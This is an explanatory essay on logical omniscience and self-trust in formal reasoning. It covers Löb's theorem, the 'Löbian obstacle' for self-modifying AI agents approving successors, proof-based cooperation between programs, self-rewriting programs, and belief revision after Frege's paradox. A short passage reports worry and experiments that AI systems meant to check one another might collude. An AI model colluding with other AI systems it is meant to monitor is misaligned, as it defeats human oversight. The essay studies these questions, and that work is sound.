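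Critics doubt that knowing every consequence of one's premises is an ideal of rationality. Garber thinks someone can be rational without knowing the smallest prime above a million, just as they can without knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. Dogramaci borrows a principle from Gilbert Harman, who advised against cluttering the mind with trivial consequences. The principle requires people to draw a conclusion only if they are, or should be, interested in it and either it follows simply or they recognise that it follows. Kelly meets the first condition, since she should certainly be interested in whether she is in danger. Christensen had compared ideal rationality to ideal chess, which is also beyond any human. Dogramaci answers that a chess player has to move, but a thinker can often form no opinion. This answer is less help to someone who has to bet on the digit, since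 she has to make a choice just as the chess player does.

Elga and Rayo describe a case in which Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a very hard logic problem within seconds, but Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note. It is obviously reasonable for Watson to read the note. Standard decision theory can't explain why, since it treats Watson as already certain of the answer.

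### Only what one has worked out

In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that the probability axioms should apply to people only as far as they know the relevant logic. They must be certain of a logical truth if they know it is one, and must add the probabilities of two claims if they know that the claims cannot both be true.

*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) develops this using Hacking's idea of personally possible worlds, which are those a person hasn't yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. In the case of the digit of pi, someone who has given no thought to the words "even" and "odd" has four possibilities: the digit is both, only even, only odd or neither. Once she realises that every digit is either even or odd but not both, two possibilities remain, and her probabilities for them must add up to 1. If she then calculates the digit, one possibility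 remains.

Pettigrew uses a theorem of Good's about the value of information to work out whether she should do the calculation. Suppose she will win £10 if she names the parity correctly and nothing otherwise. She gives each answer a probability of 1/2, so a guess is worth £5 to her and knowing the answer is worth £10. She should therefore do the calculation if the time and effort matter less to her than £5. Kelly's inference takes almost no time or effort, so she has no excuse for missing it. A being that could calculate instantly and without effort would have no excuse for missing any logical truth. Pettigrew thus agrees with Smithies about unlimited reasoners, but on different grounds, which also explain why the rest of us are often right not to calculate.

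Dogramaci's rules apply to what people are in a position to know, so that they can't avoid an obvious conclusion by refusing to believe it. He adds rules about reasoning over time. If someone is considering whether a digit is even or odd, and can know that exactly one is true, she must use that knowledge to make her probabilities for the two add up to 1. She may remain uncertain about which is true until she has a proof or some other way of knowing the digit.

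But neither Pettigrew's norms nor Dogramaci's give her a reason to settle on 1/2. She could be 99% sure of "even" for no reason and still satisfy all of these norms. An obvious reason for 1/2 is that even and odd digits have been about equally common so far, but to use it she has to assume that distant digits resemble earlier ones.

### A bookmaker who can calculate

One of the main arguments for omniscience is about betting. A **Dutch book** is a set of bets that are each acceptable by a person's own probabilities but together lose money in every possible world. According to the Dutch book argument, having probabilities that expose one to such a loss is irrational.

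Suppose the digit is even. A bettor who gives this a probability of 1/2 will sell a ticket for 50p that pays £1 if the digit is even. She loses 50p in every logically possible world, because the digits of pi are the same in all of them, so the standard argument counts her as irrational. But only a bookmaker who had calculated the digit would know which ticket to buy. A bookmaker with inside information about a horse race could profit from her in much the same way, and this wouldn't show that she was irrational. Unlike the digit, the race has a different result in some other possible world, but she can't use this difference because she can't tell which results of the calculation are possible.

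Hacking's answer is to test her against a bookmaker who knows no more than she does. This bookmaker can still exploit some mistakes. If she gives "even" 50% and "odd" 60%, she will pay £1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay £1, and neither she nor the bookmaker needs to know the digit to see this. In Pettigrew's terms, she loses in every world that she hasn't ruled out. Eells objected that if neither she nor the bookmaker notices an incoherence, she counts as rational however obvious it is. Pettigrew partly answers this objection by taking the effort of reasoning into account, since she can then be at fault for not doing an easy piece of reasoning.

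A careful bettor would also treat the offer as evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the bookmaker has calculated the digit and will buy the winning ticket, and an 80% chance that he will pick a ticket at random. When he asks to buy "even", her probability that the digit is even should rise from 50% to 60%, so she should ask for at least 60p. Her 20% estimate is now one of her premises, and if it is too low, she will still lose money on average.

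### Several sets of probabilities

Elga and Rayo drop the assumption that a person has one set of probabilities for every purpose. They describe someone who can spell "dreamt" and would agree that it is an English word ending in "mt", but can't think of it when a crossword has blanks followed by those letters. The information is available to her for one task but not the other. Elga and Rayo therefore represent a person with a table that lists situations and gives a coherent set of probabilities for each. A competent reasoner has to recognise the obvious implications among the sentences she is attending to, but not all obvious implications at once. As her attention moves, each step adds to every row of the table whatever it has made obvious.

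In their example, Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S means "it is sunny" and W means "it is windy":

((S and not-W) or S) and (not-(W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

At first Watson thinks the bet might be worth taking. Then he notices that the first part is true exactly when S is, the last part is true exactly when W is, and the middle part rules out S and W both being true. The bet can't win, so he declines it.

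The digit of pi works in the same way, except that the calculation is far longer. Before doing it, Watson can give "the digit is even" a probability of 1/2, and each line becomes obvious when he gets to it. However, every world in Elga and Rayo's model is possible, and pi has the same digits in every possible world. The model therefore has to represent his doubt as doubt about whether the sentence is true, which depends partly on what its words mean. This is an odd description of someone who fully understands the words but hasn't done the calculation.

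Watson also has to choose what to think about. Elga and Rayo treat this like any other choice, so he should attend to whichever part of the sentence has the highest expected utility. But deciding whether to think takes thought, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. They acknowledge this regress and say that at some point he must choose without deliberating further.

### Stopping early

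Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, proposed in the 1950s that people often **satisfice**, which means that they set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it instead of looking for the best one. Suppose someone is selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, any price between £200,000 and £300,000 is equally likely, and waiting for each offer costs £2,000. With an aspiration level of £250,000, the seller needs two offers on average and ends up with about £271,000 after costs. With a level of £280,000, the seller needs five and ends up with £280,000, which is the best possible average. At £299,000, waiting costs about two thirds of the price, and at £310,000 the house never sells.

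Satisficing requires almost no calculation, but finding the best aspiration level requires knowing the range of offers and the cost of waiting. Simon let the level rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, so the seller who wants £310,000 would eventually accept less. The seller still needs a starting level and a rule for how fast to change it, and a seller who accepts the second offer won't find out what the fifth would have been.

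In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian instead ask which program a designer should install on a given machine. A program has **bounded optimality** if no other program the machine can run has a higher expected utility across the environments it may face. Because finding the best program is usually impractical, they also define a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it handles sufficiently hard problems at least as well as the best program does on the original machine.

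Suppose a machine is asked questions about digits of pi and earns £10 for each one it answers correctly within a minute. It can calculate early digits in time but not distant ones, and it has only enough memory for one of two programs. The first always guesses and earns an average of £5 a question. The second always calculates, so it earns £10 on each question about early digits and nothing on the rest. If 70% of the questions are about early digits, calculating earns an average of £7 and is better. If only 30% are, it earns £3 and guessing is better.

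Neither program has to decide how long to think, so the regress never starts inside the machine. The designer has already made that decision, using a description of the machine, a utility function and a probability distribution over environments. If the designer expects 70% early digits and the true figure is 30%, the installed program does £2 worse per question than guessing would. On a larger machine, the designer could install a program that records the questions and switches between calculating and guessing. But whether the extra code is worth the time and memory it uses also depends on how likely the designer thinks such a mistake is.

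## A theorem prover that cannot certify itself

A theorem prover with unlimited time can find every consequence of its axioms, but it may still be unable to prove that the axioms are consistent or that its theorems are true. More computing power would help the machine that answers questions about pi reach the trillionth digit, but it doesn't help the prover, because the proofs it would need can't be derived from its axioms.

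### Gödel's second theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that a formal system S cannot prove its own consistency if it meets three conditions:

- S is consistent.
- A machine can check which sentences are axioms of S.
- S contains enough arithmetic. **Peano arithmetic** (PA), the standard set of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers, is more than enough.

An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. The system of sums with the axiom 0 + 0 = 0 is consistent but fails the third condition, because its sentences are too simple to express that it is consistent.

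Richer systems can express it through a code that gives every sentence and every proof a number. "The number n codes a proof of 0 = 1" is then a claim about n that a calculation can settle, and "S is consistent" becomes the claim that no number codes such a proof. Let □A stand for "S proves A", translated into arithmetic in the standard way, and let → stand for "if … then". Three rules hold for any S that contains PA and has axioms a machine can check:

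1. If S proves A, then S proves □A, because S can check a finished proof by calculation.
2. S proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B, because one more step joins the two proofs.
3. S proves that if □A, then □□A. This is the first rule again, now proved inside S.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb used these rules to prove a more general result:

If S proves □A → A, then S proves A.

The proof needs a self-referential sentence. Gödel's methods provide a sentence L that S proves equivalent to "if S proves L, then A". Suppose that S proves □A → A. It can then prove each of the following lines:

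| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → A | The assumption |
| 2 | L ↔ (□L → A) | How L was built |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → A) | Line 2, by rules 1 and 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □A) | Line 3, by rule 2 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Rule 3 |
| 6 | □L → □A | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → A | Lines 6 and 1 |
| 8 | L | Line 7 is the right-hand side of line 2 |
| 9 | □L | Line 8, by rule 1 |
| 10 | A | Lines 7 and 9 |

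Lines 3 to 6 show that any proof of L would yield a proof of A. The proof uses the assumption only at line 7, to conclude that if S proves L, then A is true. L is this same statement, so S has proved L, and A follows.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. "If PA proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true" seems like a modest claim that anyone who trusts PA should accept. But PA can prove this claim only if it can also prove the conjecture.

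The **soundness schema** of S is the set of all sentences of the form □A → A. By Löb's theorem, S proves □A → A only if it proves A. For example, it can prove "if S proves 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4" because it proves 2 + 2 = 4. To prove the whole schema, S would have to prove every sentence, so a consistent S cannot do it.

Gödel's theorem is the case where A is 0 = 1. Since S can refute 0 = 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 means that S does not prove 0 = 1, or in other words that S is consistent. If S proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1.

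### What a certificate would be worth

A proof in S that S is sound would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system also proves its own soundness. If the three rules hold, Löb's theorem implies that only an inconsistent system can prove its whole soundness schema. Anyone who found such a proof should therefore stop using the system.

A system's theorems about its own faults can be just as misleading. If PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" creates no contradiction. The new system proves that it is inconsistent even though it is consistent.

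A mathematician can accept this because she can have reasons for trusting PA that are not proofs in PA, but a machine that may act only on proofs cannot use such reasons.

### An agent that acts only on proof

Suppose a machine controls a valve and may open it only after proving, in S, a sentence A that guarantees the pressure will stay within limits. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes four situations in which such a machine seems to have all the reason it needs but may not act:

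- **An assistant's proof.** The machine builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. This tells the machine that □A is true, but it can't get from □A to A. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows how the check will turn out.
- **A proof too long to write.** The machine has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A itself is astronomically long.
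- **One case at a time.** A says that something holds for every number n. The machine has proved that S can prove each case, but it can't conclude that all the cases are true.
- **Either way.** The machine has proved "A or □A". In both cases A ought to be true, but the machine can't derive it.

The third situation arises even for S's own consistency. Let B(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S can prove that every B(n) has a proof in S. If n doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1, a calculation in S proves B(n), and if it does, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including B(n). But "B(n) for every n" is the consistency of S, so S cannot prove it.

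One could let the machine open the valve after a proof of either A or □A. This deals with the first two situations but not the others. Ignoring every □ would be too permissive, because PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Without the references to proof, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

### Approving a successor

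The machine's difficulties grow when it tries to hand its work to another agent or rewrite its own program. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Yudkowsky introduced a draft paper on this problem that he wrote with Marcello Herreshoff. An agent "tiles" if it approves building agents very similar to itself, which can approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of floor tiles.

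Yudkowsky studies proofs because small risks add up. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of introducing a fatal error, the chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites without one is about 37%. Valid proofs from true axioms never lead to a false conclusion, however many are used, so the remaining risk is that an axiom is false.

Suppose an agent, the parent, has a goal G and acts only if it can prove that the action achieves G. It considers building a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. By reading the successor's program, the parent can prove, for every action b:

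successor does b → □(successor does b → G)

In words, the successor acts only when it has a proof that the action achieves the goal. But the parent's own rule requires something else:

successor does b → G

To get from the first line to the second, the parent has to remove the □, which requires an instance of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that instance only if it can already prove that this action would achieve G. It could perhaps prove this for each action on a short list, but then it would be doing the successor's thinking in advance and would gain little from the successor being cleverer. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want a parent to be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. They call this requirement the Vingean principle.

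This difficulty is called the **Löbian obstacle**. The parent can't approve a copy of itself, even if the copy's axioms are all true, its program has no errors, and the parent has verified that program line by line.

### Weaker and weaker successors

The parent can approve a successor with weaker axioms. Let PA₀ be ordinary PA, and let each later system add the axioms that whatever the previous system proves is true. An agent that reasons in PA₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in PA₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in PA₉₈. After 100 handovers, the agent in charge reasons in PA₀ and can't approve a successor as strong as itself.

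Starting from an infinite level doesn't help. The system PA_ω combines all the finite levels, so an agent that uses it can approve a successor at any of them. But it has to choose one, perhaps the billionth, and after that each handover uses up a level. The same is true of higher infinite levels, because any descending sequence of levels ends after finitely many steps.

Each agent in this chain can also prove less than the one before. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows more new heads after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whichever heads they cut. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, and it can prove that such a proof exists for every height. But it can't prove the result for all heights at once. PA₁ can, because its extra axioms imply that what PA proves for each height is true. If an agent using PA₁ hands over to a successor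 using PA₀, the successor can't prove this theorem.

### Two technical devices

One repair that fails is to call an action acceptable if it is safe or if S proves that it is acceptable. This is meant to ensure that any chain of proofs about proofs eventually ends in a proof of safety. But the definition implies, for every action, that if S proves the action is acceptable, then it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, S then proves that every action is acceptable, including the dangerous ones.

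Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that technically work. The first reverses the chain: an agent using system T₀ trusts T₁, an agent using T₁ trusts T₂, and so on without end. The simplest version fails. Adding one to every index turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ can prove this, so it can prove its own soundness, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

The system Tₙ therefore trusts Tₙ₊₁ only if the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard system of set theory. If ZF is consistent, every n passes this test, and an agent can check any particular n by calculation, so each agent can approve the next. But T₀ can't prove that every n passes, so it can't prove its own soundness.

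T₀ proves that some n fails the test, and therefore that ZF is inconsistent. If mathematicians are right that ZF is consistent, this conclusion is false. The agent can't discover its mistake by checking numbers, because however many pass, the supposed contradiction could always be further on. It can also prove that a program searching for a contradiction in ZF will eventually find one, and it might wait forever for the result.

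In the second construction, all the agents use a single system, with a new symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. The system has this axiom for each sentence A:

if κ > 0 and the system proves A, then A is true with κ − 1 in place of κ

This is safe for any value of κ. If κ is 0, the axiom never applies. If all the axioms are true when κ is 5, then everything the system proves is true when κ is 5, which is what the axiom requires when κ is 6. The same reasoning works from each value of κ to the next.

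If a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, its parent has reason to believe that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps, provided κ is above 0. The designers can see that κ could be as large as they like, so the guarantee can cover any number of steps. But the agent can't prove that κ is above 0. It is also unclear what κ represents, or what it would mean for an agent to have beliefs about it.

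### Assertible sentences

Weaver leaves the arithmetic unchanged and adds the notion of an **assertible** sentence, one for which there is a perfect justification. This justification need not be a proof in any particular formal system. One of his axioms allows the step from A to "A is assertible". He omits the reverse step, from "A is assertible" to A, because it would assume that every justification is sound, including any that relied on that step.

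Under a further axiom, all the main axioms are assertible. Other axioms ensure that whatever follows from assertible sentences by the system's rule of inference is assertible too. By going through a proof line by line, the system can therefore prove that each of its theorems is assertible. It can also prove that its consistency is assertible. This doesn't contradict Gödel, because the system can't go on to prove that it is consistent.

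These axioms also have to handle sentences that refer to themselves. Let N be the sentence "N is not assertible". If N were true, it would be assertible by the first axiom, which contradicts N, so N is false. In ordinary logic it would follow that N is assertible. Its denial is assertible too, since Weaver's system has just proved it, and together they would make 0 = 1 assertible. Weaver avoids this by reasoning about assertibility in intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or false.

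He then changes the rule for acting so that if a proof of A allows an action, a proof that A is assertible allows it too. This resolves all four situations with the valve. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine concludes that A is assertible and opens the valve. If it has proved "A or □A", then A is assertible in either case. If S proves each case of a general claim, then each case is assertible and, by another of Weaver's axioms, so is the general claim.

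The system's conclusion that "every theorem is assertible" rules out very little, because if S is consistent, one can satisfy all of Weaver's axioms by declaring every sentence assertible. The protection comes instead from a theorem that Weaver proves outside the system. If the axioms of S are true, the enlarged system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible.

A false axiom can have disastrous results even if the system is consistent. Suppose S is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". The enlarged system then proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and from this it can prove that any other sentence is assertible too. Weaver's rule would then permit a machine to open the valve at any pressure.

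Delegating actions remains harder than delegating proofs, since the parent has to approve in advance every judgment its successor might make. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to let the successor think but not act. For agents that do act, he uses an endless list of unspecified numbers in which each is one more than the next. The parent must prove that its action makes the goal "assertibly assertibly … assertible", with as many repetitions as the first number. Each later agent needs one fewer repetition than the agent before it, which allows each agent to approve the next.

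No ordinary whole numbers could form such a list, because counting down from any of them eventually reaches zero. The list creates no contradiction, since any proof mentions only finitely many of its entries. Weaver admits that this solution is nonstandard and thinks a nonstandard solution is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem.

### Giving up one of the rules

The proof of Löb's theorem uses all three rules about □, so giving up any one of them would block the proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) gives up the third rule in logics of knowledge and belief, where □A means that the agent knows or believes A. For belief, this rule says that someone who believes A also believes that they believe it, which philosophers call positive introspection. Ahrenbach shows that several standard logics become inconsistent if agents can consider self-referential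 sentences, and he proposes two logics without positive introspection. In these, an agent can believe something without believing that it does, which seems true of people.

But blocking Löb's proof doesn't make general self-trust possible. Suppose one adds an axiom that the agent believes its own beliefs are true, and let N be "I do not believe N". The agent then believes that if it believes N, N is true and so it doesn't believe N. It therefore believes that it doesn't believe N. That is N itself, so the agent believes N. Since the logic proves that the agent believes N, the first rule implies that the agent also believes that it believes N. Its beliefs are therefore inconsistent, even without positive introspection.

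Knowledge raises a worse problem, because Ahrenbach keeps the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Let N now be "I do not know N". If the agent knew N, then N would be true and the agent would not know it, so the agent does not know N. This argument proves N. By the first rule, the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so it does know N. This contradiction is a version of the paradox of the knower, and it arises in Ahrenbach's logics if they allow the self-referential sentences he wants them to handle.

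Another option is to weaken the arithmetic. The logician and computer scientist Dan Willard has constructed consistent systems that prove their own consistency. They use subtraction and division as basic operations and can't prove that every two numbers have a product, so Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them. They still have some use, because one can add many true general statements about numbers without losing consistency.

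An agent using one of these systems could certify its own consistency, but it could not prove that multiplication always gives an answer. In Willard's best-known systems, the certification also covers only proofs in a restricted format, which makes some proofs far longer than usual. To approve a successor, the agent also needs more than consistency. It has to prove that the successor's conclusions are true, and a consistent system can still prove falsehoods.

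### Is there an obstacle at all?

Morgan Rogers argues in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* that the problem rests on a misreading of Löb's theorem. A logic L consists of symbols and rules, and its soundness depends on how the symbols relate to the world. An agent that uses L must already expect L's conclusions to be true, or it would have no reason to act on them. This expectation lies outside L, so L doesn't need to prove it. The expectation applies to every valid proof in L, whoever produced it, so the agent can trust an assistant's proofs as much as its own.

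A commenter replied that an agent with this extra belief is in effect using a stronger logic, L′, which includes the claim that L is sound. It can trust agents that use only L, but not one that shares its extra belief. Rogers answered that the other agent's further beliefs don't matter as long as it produces valid proofs in L. The commenter then asked for the design of an agent that would behave differently from the one in the original paper. Rogers said that the agent's reasoning stays the same, and that the only change is to stop requiring a proof of soundness.

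Rogers is right about assistants that only prove theorems. The valve machine needs no proof that S is sound if its designers let it act on any valid proof in S, or on a proof that one exists. But this redesigns the agent by changing its rule for acting, much like Weaver's redesign. It also doesn't settle whether to switch on a successor that will act by itself. The parent has to reach a conclusion about all the successor's future actions, which requires believing that L is sound. If the successor is to approve a third agent in the same way, it needs that belief too, so the parent has to trust L′, which raises the same problem one level up.

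Some readers of Yudkowsky's announcement accepted the mathematics but doubted that it mattered. One suggested that the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts its own weights, was as good a model of a self-improving AI as an agent that acts on proofs. With so many possible models, work on any one of them seemed very unlikely to be relevant. Yudkowsky replied that research has to start somewhere, and that a precise model makes it possible to say what is missing. By analogy, he said, someone who can't say how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power doesn't yet understand the game well enough to build a real chess program.

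This is a fair defence of studying the problem, but doesn't show that real machines will face it. Yudkowsky himself says that the paper is far from how a realistic AI would work. Its methods rely on theorems staying proved whatever else the agent learns, whereas new evidence can lower a probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason by probability.

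### Programs that read each other's code

The same theorem can help programs cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. One such program, DupocBot, searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

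If we ignore the limit on proof length, two copies of DupocBot will cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to start an endless regress. Let C be the sentence "both copies cooperate". If S proves C, each copy will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and C will be true. This argument can be formalised in S, so S proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, S then proves C, so the copies find the proof and cooperate.

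The agent with a successor couldn't obtain a general assurance that □A → A, but here the programs' code makes this true for one particular sentence A. Ahrenbach describes Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem, which covers proofs of limited length. With it, the argument works for real programs if the limit is high enough.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked results of this kind with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. They contrast DupocBot with CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. DupocBot can cooperate with opponents whose code differs from its own, and no opponent can exploit it, because a proof guarantees that the opponent will cooperate. That guarantee depends on their assumption that S is sound. If S could prove something false about an opponent, DupocBot might cooperate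 with a program that defects.

Cooperation between programs isn't always good for people. Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI systems meant to check one another might collude instead. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs that could learn more about one another cooperated more.

### Self-reference in language models

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, connect self-reference with AI systems that improve themselves. They start from a theorem by Stephen Kleene, which guarantees that a program can obtain and use its own source code. It follows that some program can simulate itself for a limited number of steps. Adding a procedure that evaluates the simulation and another that changes the code produces a program that inspects and rewrites itself. They prove that a self-contained program can direct changes to every part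 of itself only if it contains a description of itself and a way to read that description.

These are theorems about abstract programs. Zhang and colleagues apply them to language models by analogy, and say that the results "do not establish that current LLMs already satisfy these conditions". Their evidence about language models comes from a survey of experiments, which they interpret as showing that the models have only partial and unreliable self-knowledge. They also note that nobody has shown that a deployed model can read and control its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This makes it reasonable to doubt that current models can redesign themselves completely, but it doesn't prove that they can't keep improving by other means.

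Even a program that met all the conditions would not have certified itself. It could run its own code and observe the result, but it would need a standard to judge whether the result is an improvement, and that standard could be wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement.

They also show that their program can match Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected score. Schmidhuber proved that each such change is the best one available by the machine's own standard. His proof assumes that the machine's formal system is consistent, which the machine can't prove for itself.

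## A mathematician who gives up or adds an axiom

A machine that acts only on proofs from fixed axioms has no way to drop one of them, but mathematicians have sometimes had to. Gottlob Frege, a German logician, spent decades trying to derive arithmetic from logic. His system dealt with concepts, such as "is a positive even number below 8", and with their extensions. An extension is roughly the set of objects that fall under a concept, here 2, 4 and 6, and Frege counted extensions as objects too. His **Basic Law V** was:

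the extension of F = the extension of G if and only if exactly the same objects fall under F and G

He also relied on **comprehension**, the principle that every condition one can write down defines a concept, and he assumed that every concept has an extension.

In June 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about a predicate that applies to exactly those predicates that do not apply to themselves. *Frege's Way Out* (Besler, Miszczyński and Sitek, 2024) points out that Russell was commenting on an earlier book, and that Frege himself saw that the problem also affected his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*. *Frege's Theorem and Foundations for Arithmetic* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) describes a short derivation of the contradiction. Let R be the concept "is the extension of some concept that it does not fall under", and let r be the extension of R.

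1. Suppose r falls under R. Then r is the extension of some concept F that r does not fall under. F and R have the same extension, so by Law V the same objects fall under both. Therefore r does not fall under R, which contradicts the supposition.
2. So r does not fall under R. But then r is the extension of a concept that it does not fall under, namely R itself, so r does fall under R.

### Frege's repair and some others

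The first volume of *Basic Laws* had been in print since 1893, and the second was about to appear. Frege added an afterword to the second volume with a weaker law, under which two concepts have the same extension if the same objects fall under both, with the possible exception of that extension itself. This blocks the first step above, because r may now fall under one of F and R but not the other.

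The repair failed. In 1938 the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski sketched a proof that the amended system implies "a = b" for any two objects, including 0 and 1, which makes it useless for arithmetic. W. V. Quine later published a more general version of the proof. Cook's *Diagonalization, the Liar Paradox, and the Inconsistency of the Formal System* shows that one can also construct the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") in Frege's system, and that the amendment doesn't prevent it.

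Frege blamed Law V partly because he already had doubts about it. In the foreword of 1893 he had written that if anyone disputed his logic, it could only be over this law. Later logicians have found several other ways to avoid the contradiction:

- **Restrict comprehension.** Kai Wehmeier proved that one can keep Law V, without contradiction, if only fairly simple conditions define concepts.
- **Replace Law V.** Frege needed it mainly to derive what philosophers now call Hume's Principle, that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs if and only if one can pair them off exactly. This principle is consistent, and the usual axioms of arithmetic follow from it.
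- **Restrict what the language can express.** Hamkins (2022), in *Fregean abstraction in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory*, defines extensions within ordinary set theory and proves Law V for every pair of definable classes. On his account, Russell's argument shows that no formula can express "x falls under the concept whose extension is y", which one would need in order to define R.

### Which premise to blame

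Let p be comprehension, and let q be the claim that Law V is false. Russell's argument then amounts to "if p then q", and Law V is not-q. Any two of these three sentences are consistent, but all three together are not, so there are three largest consistent subsets:

| Keep | Give up |
|---|---|
| p, "if p then q" | Law V |
| "if p then q", not-q | Comprehension |
| p, not-q | Russell's argument |

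Giving up Russell's argument requires a weaker logic, and some logicians have built set theories on one.

The standard theory of such choices comes from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's *On the logic of theory change* (1985). Two of them had previously studied changes in legal codes, where repealing one provision may require repealing others that imply it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, their model is still the core of the field. To give up a sentence, the reasoner lists the largest subsets of its beliefs that don't imply the sentence, selects one or more of them, and keeps the beliefs that all the selected subsets share. To accept a sentence that conflicts with its beliefs, it first gives up the sentence's denial and then adds the sentence.

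In the example, the sentence to give up is the contradiction. A reasoner that selects only one subset keeps two of its three beliefs. If it selects the two subsets that contain Russell's argument, it keeps only that argument. If it treats all three subsets alike, it keeps none of its beliefs, because no belief is in all three.

Gärdenfors had earlier proposed conditions that any rational way of giving up a belief should meet. Alchourrón and colleagues proved that these conditions allow exactly the procedures that select subsets in this way. The conditions therefore don't favour one selection over another. Some supplementary conditions require the reasoner to select the best subsets according to a consistent ranking, but they allow any such ranking.

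In 1988 Gärdenfors and Makinson reformulated this as a ranking of sentences by **entrenchment**. If a reasoner can't keep both of two sentences, it gives up the less entrenched one. If A implies B, then B must be at least as entrenched as A, because nobody can consistently give up B and keep A. Frege should have given up whichever of comprehension and Law V he ranked lower. The contradiction doesn't determine that ranking, so the ranking is a further premise.

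The theory also places logical truths at the top of every ranking, so the reasoner can never give them up. If "if p then q" is a truth of logic, the reasoner can't choose the last row of the table. In the main version of the theory, the reasoner also believes every consequence of its beliefs. Frege would therefore have believed every sentence in his language from 1893 on, since everything follows from a contradiction. To model him, one has to apply the theory to a list of axioms, as in the table, rather than to everything they imply.

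### Revising the ranking

The 1985 theory specifies which beliefs a reasoner should hold after a change, but not what its new ranking should be. It therefore doesn't specify how a first change of mind should affect a second.

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl gave an example of the problem in 1997. Someone sees a strange animal that looks like a bird, then sees that it is red. An expert later examines it and reports that it isn't a bird. Should the observer still believe it is red?

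To answer this, one can rank the possibilities by how implausible they are, giving 0 to those the observer takes seriously. The observer believes whatever is true in all the possibilities ranked 0. Craig Boutilier's rule makes the most plausible red possibility the most plausible of all and leaves the order of the others unchanged. Abhaya Nayak's rule makes every red possibility more plausible than every possibility of another colour.

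| | Red bird | Other bird | Red non-bird | Other non-bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After seeing red, Boutilier | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| After seeing red, Nayak | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

When the expert rules out the birds, Boutilier's observer is left with two equally plausible possibilities and no longer has a view about the colour, although nobody has questioned the colour. Nayak's observer still believes that the animal is red. That is clearly better here, but Nayak's rule would also let a glimpse in bad light outrank everything the observer had learned before. Darwiche and Pearl's own conditions for repeated revision permit both rules. In Wolfgang Spohn's 1988 theory, each piece of evidence comes with a number for its strength, much as in Jeffrey's rule for probabilities, and the reasoner has to take that number as given.

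So a reasoner can revise its ranking if it has a rule for doing so, but it then relies on that rule. Adding a ranking of rules would only repeat the problem. People's rankings also change in ways that none of these rules describes. Frege at first changed only Law V, but in his last years he gave up deriving arithmetic from logic and tried to base it on geometry.

### Adding consistency, again and again

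A mathematician who trusts Peano arithmetic (PA) can also add to it. Since PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, the claim that it is consistent is a natural new axiom. The stronger theory can't prove its own consistency either, so one can repeat the step:

T₀ = PA

T₁ = T₀ + "T₀ is consistent"

T₂ = T₁ + "T₁ is consistent", and so on

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Alan Turing studied what happens when the sequence continues past all the finite stages. Stage ω combines them into a single theory, and stage ω + 1 adds the claim that this theory is consistent. Turing's own sequences added a version of the soundness schema, but his main argument works equally well with consistency.

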